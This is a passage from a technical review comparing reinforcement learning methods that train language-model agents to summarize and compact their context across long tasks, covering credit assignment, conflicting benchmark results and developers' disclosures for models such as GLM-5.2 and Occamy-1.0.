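SuffiCE did best in all six comparisons. On SciWorld with the larger model, summaries trained only on task results scored 81.5, while discarding everything except the latest turn scored 81.2. So without a separate training signal for summaries, the model learned almost nothing useful about writing them there. SuffiCE also keeps the three extra turns word for word after each compaction, which could explain some of its gain. But keeping the last three turns without any summary scored only 80.7, so the extra turns are unlikely to explain all of it.

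Other methods assign credit based on what the agent chose to remember. *ECHO* keeps the latest three turns and up to eight earlier ones that the agent selects. When an attempt succeeds, *ECHO* credits the selected turns. This avoids rewarding every dead end, but a useless turn still gets credit if the agent selects it and succeeds anyway.

### Where the results conflict

CompactionRL gained by training on all segments and Traverse by training on only the last. Both results are consistent with the view that early segments deserve smaller updates because their link to the final reward is noisier. Training on only the last segment is the extreme case in the table of discount factors, since it gives earlier segments no weight. The papers may not contradict each other, because CompactionRL never tested plain uniform credit with a critic and token averaging, and Traverse never tested a critic or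 a discount.

The agents also differed in whether they could learn to avoid compaction. In CompactionRL, the software triggers a summary when the window is nearly full, so the agent cannot learn to stop compacting. In Traverse, the agent chooses whether to compact, and noisy credit can teach it not to. AutoCompact's agent also had that choice and did well with uniform credit, but its training attempts were much shorter, at 50 steps compared with the 512 turns that Traverse allowed. Averaging over tokens may also have helped. Training Traverse with shorter attempts, or AutoCompact with longer ones, could show whether length explains the difference.

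Results also differ on how much it helps to train the summaries. In CompactionRL, leaving the summaries out of training lowered the score by 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the spread of the runs, and by 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. A smaller model's score on Terminal-Bench fell by 7.8 points. Traverse trained no summaries with reinforcement learning and still improved, probably because its fine-tuning had already taught the agent to write them. Xue and colleagues skipped such fine-tuning, and a separate signal for summaries helped most clearly in their setting.

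In Xue and colleagues' reruns, CompactionRL beat SUPO in only three of six comparisons. The SciWorld attempts with the larger model averaged about 20 steps and fewer than one compaction, so a discount across segments could make little difference. In a related case study with a 4-billion-parameter model, *ACM* (2026) observes that managing context has a measurable effect only when an agent is strong enough to sustain long attempts at hard tasks.

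The hardest disagreement to resolve seems to be about what a summary should do. RECAP and SuffiCE reward summaries that keep the agent doing what it would have done with its full history. Ma and colleagues want a summary to free the agent from a bad history. In their tests, the agent first sealed its memory after about 67,500 tokens, far below its limit of 256,000. It scored 65.2 when it chose the moment and 55.0 when software compacted the context at 90% of the limit, though the comparison may favor the first method because the agent had been trained to choose. Zhang and colleagues also found that their agent did worse when they ignored its calls to compact, even when the full history fit in the context window.

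A signal that penalizes every change in behavior would discourage this kind of fresh start. RECAP and SuffiCE also use the task reward, so a summary that helps the agent escape a dead end can earn credit despite the penalty. In RECAP's own results, GRPO with the full history and no compaction beat RECAP by 1.0 point on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, with the same total of 128,000 tokens. Whether to preserve the agent's behavior or change it probably depends on how much of the history is misleading, which none of these experiments measured.

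### What developers disclose

Developers of several open models describe how they train across context windows. Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on CompactionRL as interns at Z.ai, report that the method is part of the reinforcement learning for GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model. It has therefore been used beyond the research models in their tests, but they don't say how much it contributed to GLM-5.2.

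For Occamy-1.0, the Accio Team give each attempt exactly one outcome, however many segments it has. In the final stage of training, they follow CompactionRL and continue the critic's estimates across each rewriting of the context, treating the rewritten context as the agent's next state. They train on a summary like any other action if the agent wrote it, but use it only as context if the surrounding software did, because the model shouldn't get credit or blame for text it didn't write.

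Occamy can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are separate runs of the model with their own contexts. The main agent receives their results, but the subagents' tokens get no direct training signal under the published settings. If a subagent finds the decisive document, the main agent's tokens share the credit for the successful attempt and the subagent's tokens get none.
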